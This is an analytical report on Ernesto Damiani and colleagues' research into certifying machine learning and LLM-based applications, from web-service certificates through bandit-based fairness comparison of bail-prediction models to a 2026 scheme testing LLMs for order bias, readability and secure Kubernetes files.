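# Ernesto Damiani's research on certifying machine learning systems

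## From software certificates to the first proposal for machine learning, up to 2020

Ernesto Damiani is a computer scientist at the University of Milan and at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi. With Claudio Ardagna, Marco Anisetti, Nicola Bena and other colleagues, he studies certification, in which a trusted authority states, based on collected evidence, that a system has a given property. The group started with ordinary software and internet services. Around 2020 it turned to machine learning, where a program's behaviour comes from data, and asked how an outside authority could certify that such a system is fair, robust, private or transparent.

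According to the biographies in *Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior* (2023), Damiani leads Milan's Secure Service-oriented Architectures Research (SESAR) Laboratory. Ardagna and Anisetti are full professors in the same department, and Bena began a doctorate there in 2020. SESAR Lab's biographical page, *Ernesto Damiani*, also lists him as president of CINI, a consortium of Italian university computer science departments, and as rapporteur of a working group on AI cybersecurity at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

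Several of these researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. On 28 November 2017 the board of the Università degli Studi di Milano approved a spin-off company, Moon Cloud, that sells security assurance. The minutes, *Estratto dal verbale del Consiglio di Amministrazione* (2017), describe a plan under which Damiani, Ardagna, Anisetti and a doctoral student, Filippo Gaudenzi, would each hold 23% and the university 8%. Moon Cloud's software probes would test and monitor a customer's systems, check them against security standards, and help the customer gather evidence for certification. In 2026 *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, by Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, still listed Moon Cloud alongside the university as an affiliation for Damiani, Anisetti and Ardagna. It did not list the company for Bena, who reports working with it since November 2019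 in a CV hosted by the university. A larger market for certification would plausibly benefit Moon Cloud, so the group may have a financial interest in arguing that AI needs certificates.

### How certification works

A non-functional property describes how a system behaves rather than what task it performs. For a program that decides loan applications, treating men and women alike and keeping applicants' data secret are non-functional properties. In *A Methodology for Non-Functional Property Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2020) list thirteen such properties for machine learning. These include fairness, privacy, safety, security and transparency, as well as less contested properties such as scalability and usability.

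Assurance is any activity that gives people justified confidence that a system has a property of this kind. Certification is assurance that involves an authority. The authority first writes a certification model, which Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, define as a triple ⟨p, ToC, E⟩. The property is p, the target of certification (ToC) is the system, or part of a system, being certified, and the evidence collection model (E) specifies the tests, inspections or monitoring rules. An accredited laboratory then carries out E on the target, and the authority issues the certificate if the evidence supports p.

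*Web Service Assurance* (2012), a paper from Damiani's department in Milan and the University of Victoria in Canada, gives a small example. A service receives two encrypted texts, decrypts them, joins them and sends back the result encrypted. The property is confidentiality, made concrete by an attribute that requires the service to encrypt messages with RSA, a standard encryption method. The target is the service as it runs on one particular machine. The evidence comes from test cases, some with very long texts, because the joined result might be too long for the RSA software to encrypt and could leak. The certificate stores the outcome of each test as an encrypted text, a key and the original text, so a customer can check that they match.

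The attributes also let a computer compare certificates. For example, a certificate for integrity with a 2,048-bit RSA key also satisfies a customer who asked for 1,024 bits. Machine learning properties such as fairness have no equally obvious scale.

Tests are only one source of evidence. Ardagna and Bena, in *Non-Functional Certification of Modern Distributed Systems*, compare them with monitoring, which reads logs while a system operates and disturbs it less but gives less accurate results. Formal proofs give the strongest assurance, but they require a detailed mathematical model of the system, so developers use them mainly in fields like medicine and avionics. Whatever the source of evidence, these schemes usually assume that the authority, the laboratory and the provider are all honest, which is a large assumption when a provider's sales depend on the certificate. Ardagna and Bena state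 this assumption and list dishonest behaviour among the unsolved problems.

### From the Orange Book to services assembled at run time

The group traces test-based certification back to the "Orange Book", the US Department of Defense's criteria for judging whether a computer system is secure. The department first issued the book in August 1983 and reissued it as a defence standard in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluations*. In the foreword to the later edition, the Department of Defense (1985) wrote that the book's purpose was to provide security criteria and evaluation methods for hardware, firmware and software.

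Certification in this tradition was slow and costly. *ASSERT4SOA Advanced Security Service Certificates for SOA* (2012), by the software company SAP, collected figures for the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. A 2006 report by the US Government Accountability Office had found that an evaluation at the framework's second level of assurance cost up to $170,000 and took four to six months. An evaluation at the fourth level cost between $300,000 and $750,000 and took one to two years. The certificate was written in ordinary language, covered one version of one product, and usually left out the evidence. If the system changed, it generally had to be certified again.

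That was tolerable for a product that stayed the same for years, but it suited web services badly because an application could pick its components while running. A travel site might use one payment service for one customer and another for the next, so the combination a laboratory had examined might never exist again. Anisetti and colleagues describe this in their 2023 article as a crisis for test-based schemes, since certifying such applications required monitoring and repeated checks at run time. Their dates are imprecise. They place the crisis "in the middle of the past decade" and the response in 2012, while the project they credit with the response ran from October 2010 to September 2013, according to Università degli Studi di Milano's *Claudio A. Ardagna*.

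ASSERT4SOA was an EU-funded project in which SAP and the Milan group were partners. It took up ideas that Damiani and Antonio Maña, of the University of Malaga, had published in 2009. In its slogan, the project noted that people live in certified houses and drive certified cars, and asked "why would you use an uncertified service?" In *ASSERT4SOA*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2010) planned certificates that software could read and act on, each linking a security property to the evidence for it. An application could then search for services with the right certificates, select among them, and calculate an overall level of assurance for the combination. An independent authority would still do the assessment and sign the result, but the project wanted to automate how certificates were used after they were issued.

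These certificates also had to account for change. In the RSA example, the provider moves its service from its own machine to the cloud, and the original certificate becomes invalid because the service now shares a physical server with other people's software. *Web Service Assurance* proposes that the provider rerun the stored test suite in the new setting and obtain a fresh certificate. This is quicker and cheaper than a Common Criteria evaluation, but it may not address the new risk. The tests compare the service's inputs with its outputs, while the risk on a shared server is that a neighbouring program reads the text while it is decrypted, so a service could pass every test again and still be exposed. Automatic renewal works only if the old tests are sensitive to whatever has changed. Machine learning models raise the same problem, because their data and surroundings change all the time.

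### Why a model's code reveals so little

An inspector can find the line of code in the RSA service that encrypts the reply, but a machine learning system has no corresponding line for fairness. Suppose that two banks use identical software to train a model that approves loans, one on balanced records and the other on records of decades of discrimination. The two models may treat the same applicant differently, because their behaviour depends on the numbers each acquired in training. There can be millions or billions of these numbers, and a person cannot read them to find out what policy the model follows.

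Machine learning models are also harder to test. A conventional test case pairs an input with the correct output, and the laboratory checks that the software produces that output. With a model, the correct output is often unknown, because the model is used to predict it. Anisetti and colleagues made this point in their 2020 methodology paper and added that different training algorithms can produce models that give different answers to the same input. Their worst case was a pre-trained model, whose training the evaluator cannot control.

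One response is to control the training by checking the data for bias and setting the parameters carefully, in the expectation that the model will then behave well. SAP had earlier described a similar approach in conventional certification. A certificate under ISO 9001, the quality management standard, covers how a company makes a product. SAP called this "indirect certification" because the buyer has to accept that a sound process leads to a sound product. That is a large assumption for machine learning, and an outside authority may not be able to see the process at all.

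### The 2020 proposal

In *Certified Machine-Learning Models*, Damiani and Ardagna (2020) proposed watching the model's behaviour instead. Damiani presented the paper as a keynote at SOFSEM, a computer science conference in Limassol, Cyprus; Cyprus Conferences lists the talk for 21 January 2020. Damiani and Ardagna wanted a framework for heavily regulated fields, such as transport, energy and healthcare, that would work "even when the certifying authority is not privy to the model training". They built it on three ideas.

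They begin by using test suites to define the properties. Older schemes defined a property separately from the method of checking it. Confidentiality, for example, had a meaning before anyone wrote a test for it. Fairness has no such settled meaning, and the 2020 methodology paper counts more than twenty definitions in the literature. Group fairness, for example, requires that a favourable result be about equally likely in each group, while individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar results. Writing a test suite means choosing between these definitions. A suite might submit the same loan application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and count how often the answer changes. "Fair" then means that the model passes this suite. This definition is precise and repeatable, but it leaves much of the decision about what counts as fair to whoever writes the tests. Two authorities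 with different suites could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, each correct by its own definition.

The next method is statistical monitoring of the model while it is in use. The authority treats the model as a black box, observing only its inputs and outputs. A calculation, added here as an illustration, shows what such monitoring can establish. If a model violates a property in a fraction q of cases, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. So after 3,000 cases without a violation, the authority can say with 95% confidence that the model violates the property in fewer than one case in a thousand.

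The calculation holds only if future cases resemble the ones observed. It does not hold if an attacker searches for the rare input that makes the model fail, or if the population of users changes, though continued monitoring may let the authority notice such a change. Some violations also cannot be detected from any single case. To check group fairness, the monitor has to compare rates between groups, so it needs to know each person's group, which may be sensitive information.

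The last idea carries over from the work on web services. Damiani and Ardagna proposed combining the results from the monitors into "dynamic, virtual certificates" for applications made of several components. Such a certificate would depend on how the components currently behave, whereas a conventional one depends on a past examination. Combining the results is difficult because, if one model's output becomes another's input, the second model may receive cases unlike any that its own monitor has checked. Finding each component fair also does not establish that the whole application is fair. Three years later, Anisetti and colleagues still described composing certificates for machine learning pipelines as an open issue and left it for future work.

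The three ideas suit an outside authority because none requires access to the training data, the training code or the model's internal parameters. A developer can therefore keep its trade secrets, and a hospital can seek a certificate for a model it bought. But monitoring in operation detects a violation after it has affected somebody, which may be too late in a hospital. An authority that sees only the model's behaviour also cannot tell why it failed or whether the developer's repair will last.

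The 2020 proposal is best read as a direction for research. In 2023 the same group, including Damiani and Ardagna, wrote that no certification scheme for machine learning was yet available. By then the group had published methods for comparing models by their scores on a property. It was also proposing to certify the training data and training process along with the model, which again required access that the 2020 proposal had tried to do without.

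### Certificates and certified robustness

Machine learning researchers also use "certified" in a sense that involves no authority. A classifier f has certified robustness at an input x, within a radius r, if someone has proved that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ no larger than r. For a photograph of a road sign, this means that no change to the pixels within that limit can alter the model's answer. One way to get such a guarantee is randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and takes the majority answer. A larger majority gives a larger certified radius, and the guarantee has a small, known probability of being wrong.

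Researchers have extended this usage to language models. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* considers a customer support chatbot that an adversary might push off topic. The paper proposes an algorithm that puts a mathematical bound, which it calls a certificate, on the model's behaviour outside its intended subject.

A guarantee of this type covers every change within its limits, including ones that nobody tested, which an authority relying on test cases cannot match. But it is very narrow, showing only that the road sign classifier's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong, and it does not address privacy or fairness. An authority's certificate can address those properties and can cover a whole application, including its databases and users, but on weaker evidence. The Milan group treats the mathematical techniques as possible evidence for its own kind of certificate.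 In the worked example in their 2023 article, Anisetti and colleagues have the evaluator check a malware detector's training code for randomized smoothing. The developers had not used it, and the detector failed that part of the assessment.

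## Methods for predictive models, 2020 to 2024

The 2020 proposal left open how an authority that sees only a model's inputs and outputs should reach a verdict. To address this, Damiani and his colleagues first developed a method for comparing several models by how well each supports a property. In 2023 they proposed a scheme that also examines the data and training behind a model. Both deal with predictive models, which take a fixed set of facts about a case and return a number or a category.

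### Turning a property into a number

The comparison method treats a property as a name, such as "fairness", plus a score function that makes the property measurable. The function takes a model's observed inputs and outputs and returns a number for how well the model supports the property.

In their 2020 methodology paper, Anisetti and colleagues tried this on models that predict bail, the sum a person awaiting trial must pay to go free. They treated gender and race as protected attributes. To score one prediction, their program copies a person's record so as to cover every combination of two genders and five racial categories, leaving the age, the offence and everything else unchanged. The model predicts a bail bᵢ for each of the ten versions, and the score is the variance of these predictions:

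s = (1/10) × Σ (bᵢ − b̄)²

Here b̄ is the average of the ten predictions. The score is zero if gender and race make no difference. For one 31-year-old, a model predicted $10,000 for all five female versions and $500,000 for all five male ones, which gives a variance of about 60 billion. For a 30-year-old, another model predicted $1.65 million if the person was Black and $1.7 million otherwise.

The program counts a prediction as fair if the variance is below 200. This threshold is strict, because a gap of about $28 is enough to fail if a model distinguishes only between men and women. But the program counts all failures equally, whether the gap is $30 or $490,000. A model that often produces small gaps would therefore rank below one that occasionally produces huge ones.

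The score also does not measure how accurate the predictions are. A model that set the same bail for everyone, whatever the offense, would have a variance of zero, the best possible score. Anisetti and colleagues considered fairness more important than precision in this setting, and they did not report how accurate their models were. The score also does not detect discrimination through other facts in the record. The inputs include the facility where the person is held, and prisons usually hold men and women separately. A model could learn to set bail by facility, and changing only the gender entry would not reveal this.

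The paper's taxonomy lists thirteen properties, but the paper supplies a score function only for fairness. Among the other properties, privacy means that a model stores no information about its training data and that nobody can infer such information from its outputs. Security means robustness against attacks. Transparency means that a person should be able to step through the procedure the model applied to an input and reach the same decision. The paper divides transparency into explainability, which concerns what the model has learned and why it made a particular decision, and interpretability, which concerns predicting how the model will respond when its inputs change.

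Anisetti and colleagues left the other score functions to future work but maintained that their method could handle any property. This is doubtful for transparency. A person might follow a small decision tree by hand but not a large neural network, even if the two gave identical answers to every input. A score based only on inputs and outputs would be the same for both. Interpretability looks easier to score, since an evaluator can change an input and observe the effect.

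### Comparing models with a multi-armed bandit

Given a score function, the 2020 paper uses a method called the multi-armed bandit to find the best model without running every model on every record. The name comes from the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds and wants to find the best one without wasting many coins on the others. Here each machine, or "arm", is a model, and a win is a prediction that passes the fairness test.

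The program represents what it knows about each model's pass rate by a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. Its density is

f(x; α, β) = x^(α−1) (1−x)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. In effect, α counts passes and β counts failures. The average is α/(α + β), and the distribution narrows as the counts grow. The program then repeats four steps:

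1. It draws one random number from each model's distribution and picks the model with the highest number. This is called Thompson sampling. A model with a good record usually wins the draw, but a model with few tests has a wide distribution and sometimes wins too, so it gets another chance.
2. The chosen model predicts bail for all ten versions of the next person's record.
3. If the variance is below 200, the program adds to that model's α. Otherwise it adds to its β.
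4. The program checks whether it can stop. It simulates 100 sets of pass rates from the current distributions and calculates the regret in each, meaning how far the current leader falls short of the best model in that simulation, as a percentage of the leader's own pass rate. It stops when 95% of these regrets are below about 1%, provided that it has completed a minimum number of rounds.

The stopping rule allows for ties. If two models are almost equally good, choosing the worse one makes little difference, so the program can stop without determining which is better.

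Anisetti and colleagues trained a decision tree, a k-nearest neighbours model and a naive Bayes model on records from Connecticut. K-nearest neighbours bases its prediction on the most similar past cases, and naive Bayes combines the evidence from each fact as if the facts were independent. The table shows how many times the program tested each model in four experiments.

| Records available | Decision tree | K-nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes | Total tests |
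|---|---|---|---|---|
| 986,977 | 9 | 61 | 1,331 | 1,401 |
| 114,135 | 16 | 85 | 1,300 | 1,401 |
| 1,321 | 9 | 17 | 1,295 | 1,321 |
| 50 | 10 | 17 | 23 | 50 |

Naive Bayes won clearly in every experiment except the smallest, where 50 records were too few to show a strong preference. The largest experiment took about 100 seconds on a laptop and used less than 0.2% of the available records. The two largest experiments each ended after 1,401 tests, which suggests they stopped as soon as they reached the preset minimum.

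Rejecting a model after only a few tests suits a developer choosing between models better than an authority judging one of them. In the largest experiment, the program tested the decision tree only nine times, which was enough to reject it but not to estimate its pass rate with any precision.

The data may also make the program overconfident. The state's listing, *Accused Pre-Trial Inmates in Correctional Facilities*, has added a row for each person in detention every night since July 2016. A person who spends 100 nights in jail appears in 100 nearly identical rows, which the bandit treats as separate tests. The listing had more than 4 million rows when Anisetti and colleagues downloaded it in February 2020, and 11.6 million by December 2025, according to Hono's *Pretrial Length of Stay Trends* (2025). People who pay their bail at once may never appear, so the models learn mostly from people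 who could not pay or had not yet done so.

Anisetti and colleagues wrote that their method needed no human intervention, unlike fairness tools whose reports an expert has to interpret. That is true only once the program is running. Someone must first choose the protected attributes, variance as the measure, and the threshold of 200, and each choice can change the winner.

### Replacing a model while it is in use

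A model that performs best during development can do worse later, as the people it assesses change. *Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior*, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2025, extends the method to an application already in operation. The application keeps a pool of trained models and uses one at a time. Bena (2024) explains in *New Paper Accepted* that a "dynamic" bandit compares the models on successive windows of recent inputs and predictions. A window ends when the comparison is statistically significant, and the application uses the winning model in the next window.

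The bandit can carry over a fraction of what it has learned from one window to the next. Suppose a model ends a window with the distribution Beta(110, 2). Its ranking value is the mean, 110/112, or about 0.98. With 10% memory, the model starts the next window with Beta(11, 1). The first parameter is a tenth of 110, and the second is a tenth of 2, which this example rounds up from 0.2 to 1.

The model still has a good record, but each new result now affects its ranking value much more. One further failure would lower that value to 11/13, or about 0.85. If the method had kept the whole record, the same failure would have lowered it only to 110/113, or about 0.97. Keeping less of the record therefore makes the application react quickly to both a real decline and a series of chance failures.

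A model could still deteriorate badly in the middle of a window, so the method has an early replacement rule. If the model's decline passes a set threshold, the application switches models before the window ends.

*Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior* reports that the group tested the method in a real-world scenario, again with fairness as the property. Scoring fairness by variance can miss unfairness caused by switching models. If a court set bail this way, two defendants with identical records could receive different amounts because the application switched models between their cases. The score compares one model's predictions for different versions of the same person, so the variance could be zero for both defendants.

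For certification, the method's main limitation is that it only ranks the models in its pool. If every model discriminates, it selects the one that does so least often. An authority could use the same calculations to set a minimum standard, for example by requiring a 95% probability that a model's true pass rate exceeds some threshold. It would then have to justify that threshold and decide whether the certificate covers one model or the whole pool together with the rule for switching between models. The 2020 paper was about right to place the method "upstream of a certification authority".

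### Certifying the data, the training and the model

Like any method that sees only behaviour, the bandit also gives no reason for a model's poor score. In their 2023 article, Anisetti and colleagues proposed collecting evidence on the training data and the training process as well as the model. They identified four obstacles that had kept older certification schemes from working for machine learning:

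- **The target.** Older schemes describe a system as a list of components with definite behaviour, which does not fit components whose behaviour comes from training.
- **The property.** As in the 2020 proposal, a definition has to include the means of checking it. For robustness, this means specifying how the evaluator will construct attacks.
- **The evidence.** Tests of an application's interface may not be enough, because the training data shape the model. In ordinary software, the article suggests, the equivalent would be to assess the programmer's experience and skills, which certification ignores.
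- **The pipeline.** A machine learning component can itself contain other machine learning components, each of which may affect the property.

The three-factor scheme addresses the first three obstacles and leaves the pipeline for later. It replaces the single certification model with a set of three:

CM = {CM_data, CM_process, CM_model}

Each dimension of the scheme has its own property, target and evidence collection model. For integrity, for example, the evaluator would check that nobody can alter the training data, that the training process includes suitable safeguards, and that nobody can tamper with the finished model. Bena (2023), in *New Paper Accepted*, called the scheme "preliminary" and said the idea came from the group's earlier work on certifying distributed systems along several dimensions.

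The article demonstrates the scheme on a malware detector, a deep learning model that detects malicious software from measurements of a computer's performance. The property to be certified is robustness against inference-time attacks, in which an attacker disguises malware to evade a detector that is already trained.

For the data, the evaluator used an adapted version of a published technique to look for poisoned samples, which an attacker plants in the training set to distort what the model learns. The evaluator found none, so the data passed. For the process, the evaluator inspected the training code and the intermediate versions of the model saved during training. The property required two hardening techniques: adversarial training, which adds disguised examples with their correct labels to the training set, and randomized smoothing. The developers had used neither, so the process failed.

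The evaluator tested the model by constructing disguised malware and sending it to the detector. The detector had to catch more than 95% of the samples (a recall above 0.95), but it classified every one as harmless, so its recall was 0.

The data check is only loosely related to the property, because it looks for poisoning, which happens during training, and the property concerns attacks on the finished detector. The article connects the two on the grounds that poisoned samples can help malware escape detection later. That is a reason to check for poisoning, but this detector missed every disguised sample even though its data appeared clean. Passing the data check is therefore very weak evidence for the property named on the certificate.

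Anisetti and colleagues anticipated the objection that only the model's behaviour matters. They replied that the three results together let users understand how the data, the training and the model contribute to the property, and that the failure in the process explains the failure in the model. The example does not establish this explanation, though it is plausible because adversarial training is meant to prevent this kind of failure. To establish it, the group would have had to retrain the detector with the two techniques and repeat the attack. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) made that kind of comparison for a different threat in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*. They found that false labels in the training data reduced the accuracy of an ordinary random forest, a model made of many decision trees, by 9.2 percentage points on average, compared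 with 1.4 for several forests trained on separate parts of the data and combined by vote.

The 2023 article also contains an opposite example, which shows that a missing safeguard in training does not reliably predict bad behaviour. Some attacks use a model's predictions to work out whether a person's record was in the training set. According to the article, such an attack fails if the application returns only its final label, so privacy is preserved even though the developers took no specific measure to protect it. The model would pass a privacy test, but its development process would fail an inspection for privacy techniques.

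The case for the extra factors is stronger when a model passes its test. The evaluator can try only some attacks, and a detector that withstands those may fail against another. Evidence that the developers used randomized smoothing, which can provide a mathematical guarantee within stated limits, would give some confidence about attacks that nobody tried. When a model has already failed, as the malware detector did, good data and careful training can't make up for it. The article's example is therefore one where the extra factors matter least to the verdict, though they may still help the developer decide what to repair.

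The article leaves open how an authority should combine the three results. It allows a separate certificate for each factor that passes, or a single certificate that merges the results by "predefined rules", which it does not supply. Separate certificates could mislead buyers. The malware detector could be certified for the robustness of its training data even though the detector itself had caught none of the disguised malware.

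In *New Paper Accepted*, Bena (2024) describes a follow-up, written without Damiani, that applied the scheme to the group's own malware detector and two others. Its rule for merging was to award a certificate if at least one factor passed. Applied to the 2023 example, that rule would certify the detector as robust based on its data alone.

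## Certifying applications built on large language models, 2026

In the group's 2023 example, the evaluator could mark each of the malware detector's answers as right or wrong. An evaluator can rarely do this with a large language model (LLM), which writes text in reply to a request, or "prompt". If someone asks it twice for the same file, it may write two different files, and both may be acceptable. Bena and colleagues give the example of an LLM that helps to drive a car when a pedestrian is in the way. Braking and swerving may both be acceptable, and the evaluator learns which one the system does only by running the test.

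Bena and colleagues published a certification scheme for applications built on large language models in *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* in July 2026. The authority describes a set of acceptable behaviours, because a certification model for such an application can't list one expected output for each test. An application earns a certificate if the evaluator can verify at least one of these behaviours.

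### Five gaps and three types of application

Bena and colleagues identify five gaps in how people currently assess LLMs. The first is limited access to information about training. Developers of closed models such as GPT-4 reveal little about it, and even public training sets are usually too large to inspect. Most tests also measure accuracy and performance rather than non-functional properties, which lack settled definitions. For example, "robustness" can mean coping with typing errors, resisting a jailbreak (a prompt that tries to get around a model's safeguards), or writing code that works reliably in use.

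Measurement is also unreliable. Comparing outputs with reference answers takes a lot of human work and often fails to capture their meaning. Researchers therefore use a second LLM as a judge, but its ratings can depend on the order of the alternatives, and somebody has to assess the judge as well. Most methods also evaluate only a model's output, not how its developers trained it.

The scheme covers three types of LLM-based application. The group tested one example of each, all modules of a single application that checks the security of cloud systems.

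| Type | What the LLM does | Module tested |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone | Answers a user directly, as a chatbot does | Explains the results of security checks |
| Artifact generation | Writes code or a file that another component uses | Writes files for running the checks |
| Decision-making | Chooses among possible actions | Recommends which checks to run |

### A map of acceptable behaviours

The scheme collects evidence in four dimensions. Pre-training is the LLM's initial training on a huge body of text. Adaptation fits the model to a particular task through further training or examples in the prompt. Inference is the model's response to prompts. The artifact dimension covers the resulting text, file or decision and its effect on the rest of the application. The three-factor scheme did not separate general training from later adaptation, or a model's responses from their effects.

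For each dimension, the authority draws up a hypergraph, a graph in which an arrow can connect a whole set of points to another set, rather than only one point to another. Each point is a verification step, which specifies a part of the application and the check to run on it. If an arrow leaves several steps, all of them must succeed before the evaluator moves on. If several arrows leave the same step, they are alternatives, and a rule called a guard determines which one to follow based on the evidence just collected.

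The certification model is now a pair:

CM = (p, B)

Here p is only the name of the property. B contains the four hypergraphs and a fifth that combines their evidence into a verdict. As in the 2020 proposal, the checks define the property, so its meaning can vary between authorities. That could mislead buyers, who are meant to search for certificates by the property's name.

Bena and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an application that writes deployment files, which tell a group of servers how to run a program. Its developers adapted an LLM using files from public repositories, and the property to be certified is robustness. In the adaptation dimension, the evaluator first inspects those repositories. Depending on whether they contain mostly templates, the evaluator then checks for either data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, or curriculum learning, which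 starts with easy examples and moves to harder ones.

In the inference dimension, the evaluator asks the LLM for a deployment file for a service that must stay available. If the file runs several copies of the service without balancing the load between them, the evaluator checks whether it provides a way to route traffic between the copies. If the file instead includes an elastic load balancer, which adjusts the number of copies to demand, the evaluator checks that it sets a minimum and maximum number of copies. Either design can lead to a certificate.

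### From evidence to certificate

The evaluator begins at a step with no prerequisites, runs the check, and follows the arrow that the guard selects. If the next arrow also depends on a check that nobody has run yet, the evaluator goes to another starting point and comes back later. If a check fails, the evaluator abandons that route and looks for other acceptable behaviours. After visiting every starting point, the evaluator removes from the map the steps that failed or never ran, along with any others that depended on them. The application passes if the remaining map contains a complete path to the final verdict.

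In the example, a jailbreak attempt failed, and the generated file specified 11 copies of the service, a way to route traffic, a health check every ten seconds and automatic restarts. Another check, using a simple prompt, returned an error. The load balancer check never ran because the LLM had generated the other design. The evaluator pruned these two checks, found a complete path among the rest, and awarded the certificate.

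The certificate contains the original certification model and the pruned map with its evidence. A buyer can compare them and see that two checks are missing, but pruning removes both failed and unnecessary checks. The evaluator records failures separately, for example so that the developer can fix them, but the scheme's definition of a certificate does not include that record. A buyer might therefore never learn that the application failed a check.

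The example also allows two routes to the final verdict. An application can pass on adaptation, inference and the artifact, or on pre-training and adaptation alone. The second route would certify an application as robust without anyone examining a file it had written, which is hard to justify after the malware detector passed only its data check.

### Recommending security checks

The group's test application inspects cloud systems with small programs called probes, much like Moon Cloud's product. Its decision-making module receives a list of n probes and recommends the m most relevant. The property was resilience to order bias, meaning that shuffling the list should not change the recommendation.

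Bena and colleagues wrote descriptions of 100 cloud probes with the help of GPT-4.1. For each test, they drew n of them at random, put them in two different random orders, and asked the LLM to choose m from each list. The prompt told the model not to let the order affect its judgement. If the answers are the sets A₁ and A₂, the score is

bias = 1 − |A₁ ∩ A₂| / m

where |A₁ ∩ A₂| is the number of probes in both answers. If the model picks three probes each time and two of them match, the bias is 1/3. The lists had between 10 and 100 probes, and the model had to choose 3, 6, 10 or 15.

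According to Bena and colleagues, a bias of 1 means that the order fully determines the answer. But two random choices of m items from n share, on average, a fraction m/n of their items, so choosing at random gives an average bias of 1 − m/n. A model that always chose the first m probes, whatever their descriptions, would get the same average score, because shuffling puts random probes at the top. The last row of the table, calculated for this report, averages 1 − m/n over the experiment's 18 combinations of n and m.

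| Model | Lists of 10 or 25 probes | Lists of 50 to 100 probes | All lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.298 | 0.637 | 0.524 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 0.393 | 0.764 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.362 | 0.810 | 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.586 | 0.848 | 0.761 |
| Random choice | 0.623 | 0.877 | 0.793 |

DeepSeek-R1 was barely more consistent than random choice. Bena and colleagues also report that bias rose with longer lists and fell when the model had to choose more probes, but the score expected from random choice, 1 − m/n, changes in the same way. Between the shorter and longer lists, this expected score rises by 0.25. DeepSeek-R1's score rose by 0.26, so chance could account for almost all of its increase. The other three models' scores rose by 0.34 to 0.45, which suggests that longer lists made those models less consistent.

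The score may not measure the effect of order at all. LLMs often answer the same prompt differently each time, and the protocol doesn't compare answers with the order unchanged. The task also gave the models little basis for choosing, because all 100 probes suited the cloud scenario. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), a study of how LLMs select software tools, found that order mattered most when the descriptions gave the model no basis for a choice. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most models on a different task, choosing from a shuffled list of 48 titles.

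To test whether examples would encourage order bias, the group included in some prompts a sample answer that took the first or last items on a list. These samples raised the average by 0.03 for Llama and 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with a random sample answer or none. Bena and colleagues call this a high impact, but the differences are small relative to standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3.

They do not say which models deserve a certificate. An authority would set a maximum bias, and in their scheme a maximum of zero means no limit. A sensible limit would have to vary with n and m, since a bias of 0.5 is worse than chance when choosing 6 probes from 10 but much better than chance when choosing 3 from 100.

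### Explaining the results

The standalone module turns a probe's technical output into an explanation for non-experts, so the property was readability. The group took one successful and one unsuccessful result from each of ten probes and asked the model gpt-oss:20b to explain each result five times. They repeated this with four prompts that gave the model different amounts of detail.

Two formulas measured readability. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level depends on the length of words and sentences, with a limit of 12, the last year of American high school. The Dale-Chall formula depends mainly on how many words are not on a list of familiar ones, with a limit of 8.99. For every probe result, at least one of the five explanations had to meet each limit.

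The module failed with all four prompts. Its average Flesch-Kincaid grade was acceptable, between 9.7 and 11.2, but its average Dale-Chall score was between 11.4 and 12.2. *Generative AI in Heritage Practice* (2025) gives the Dale-Chall formula for texts in which more than 5% of the words are difficult:

score = 0.1579 × (percentage of difficult words) + 0.0496 × (average sentence length) + 3.6365

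If sentences average 15 words, a score of 8.99 corresponds to about 29% difficult words and 12.2 to about 49%, so roughly half the words in the explanations were unfamiliar by this standard. Some of these words are probably unavoidable, because explaining a security problem requires words like "encryption".

Bena and colleagues chose formulas to avoid the biases of an LLM judge, but the formulas track human opinion less closely than LLM judges do. In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) compared readability measures with human judgements in five collections of English texts. The LLM judges had average ranks between 2.4 and 3.2, where lower is better, while the Dale-Chall formula's was 12.4. The formulas also don't measure whether an explanation is true, so a module could pass by giving short, simple explanations that were wrong.

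### Writing deployment files

The artifact generation module writes a deployment file for a probe in the format used by Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. The property was security, which required the file to limit the program's special privileges, restrict its access to the file system, and run it as an ordinary user rather than an administrator. A fourth safeguard, running the program in an isolated sandbox, was optional. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) explains that the wrong privilege setting may give an attacker administrator access to the underlying machine.

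The group again tried four levels of prompt detail and asked for ten files at each level. Qwen3-Coder 30B included the three mandatory safeguards every time. Code Llama 70B, an older model, produced four secure files at one level, one at another, and none at the remaining two. It still passed at two levels because one secure file in ten was enough.

That rule makes the verdict depend heavily on luck. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success in a single attempt. Suppose that Code Llama writes a secure file 10% of the time. By this report's own calculation, it would pass a ten-attempt test with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and fail the other 35% of the time with no change in its quality. So the level that passed with one secure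 file may be no better than the two that failed with none.

Bena and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that developers commonly generate several answers and use the best one. They add that they needed repeated attempts because LLMs struggle to write valid files in this format. The defence works if something reliably picks out the good file. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) considers this kind of measure suitable when a person can choose among several outputs, but recommends that systems acting alone be required to succeed in every attempt. If the deployment module ran the first file it wrote, a certified Code Llama could produce an insecure deployment nine times out of ten. If the module wrote ten files, checked them and ran only a secure one, the rule would be reasonable, but the target of certification should then include the checker.

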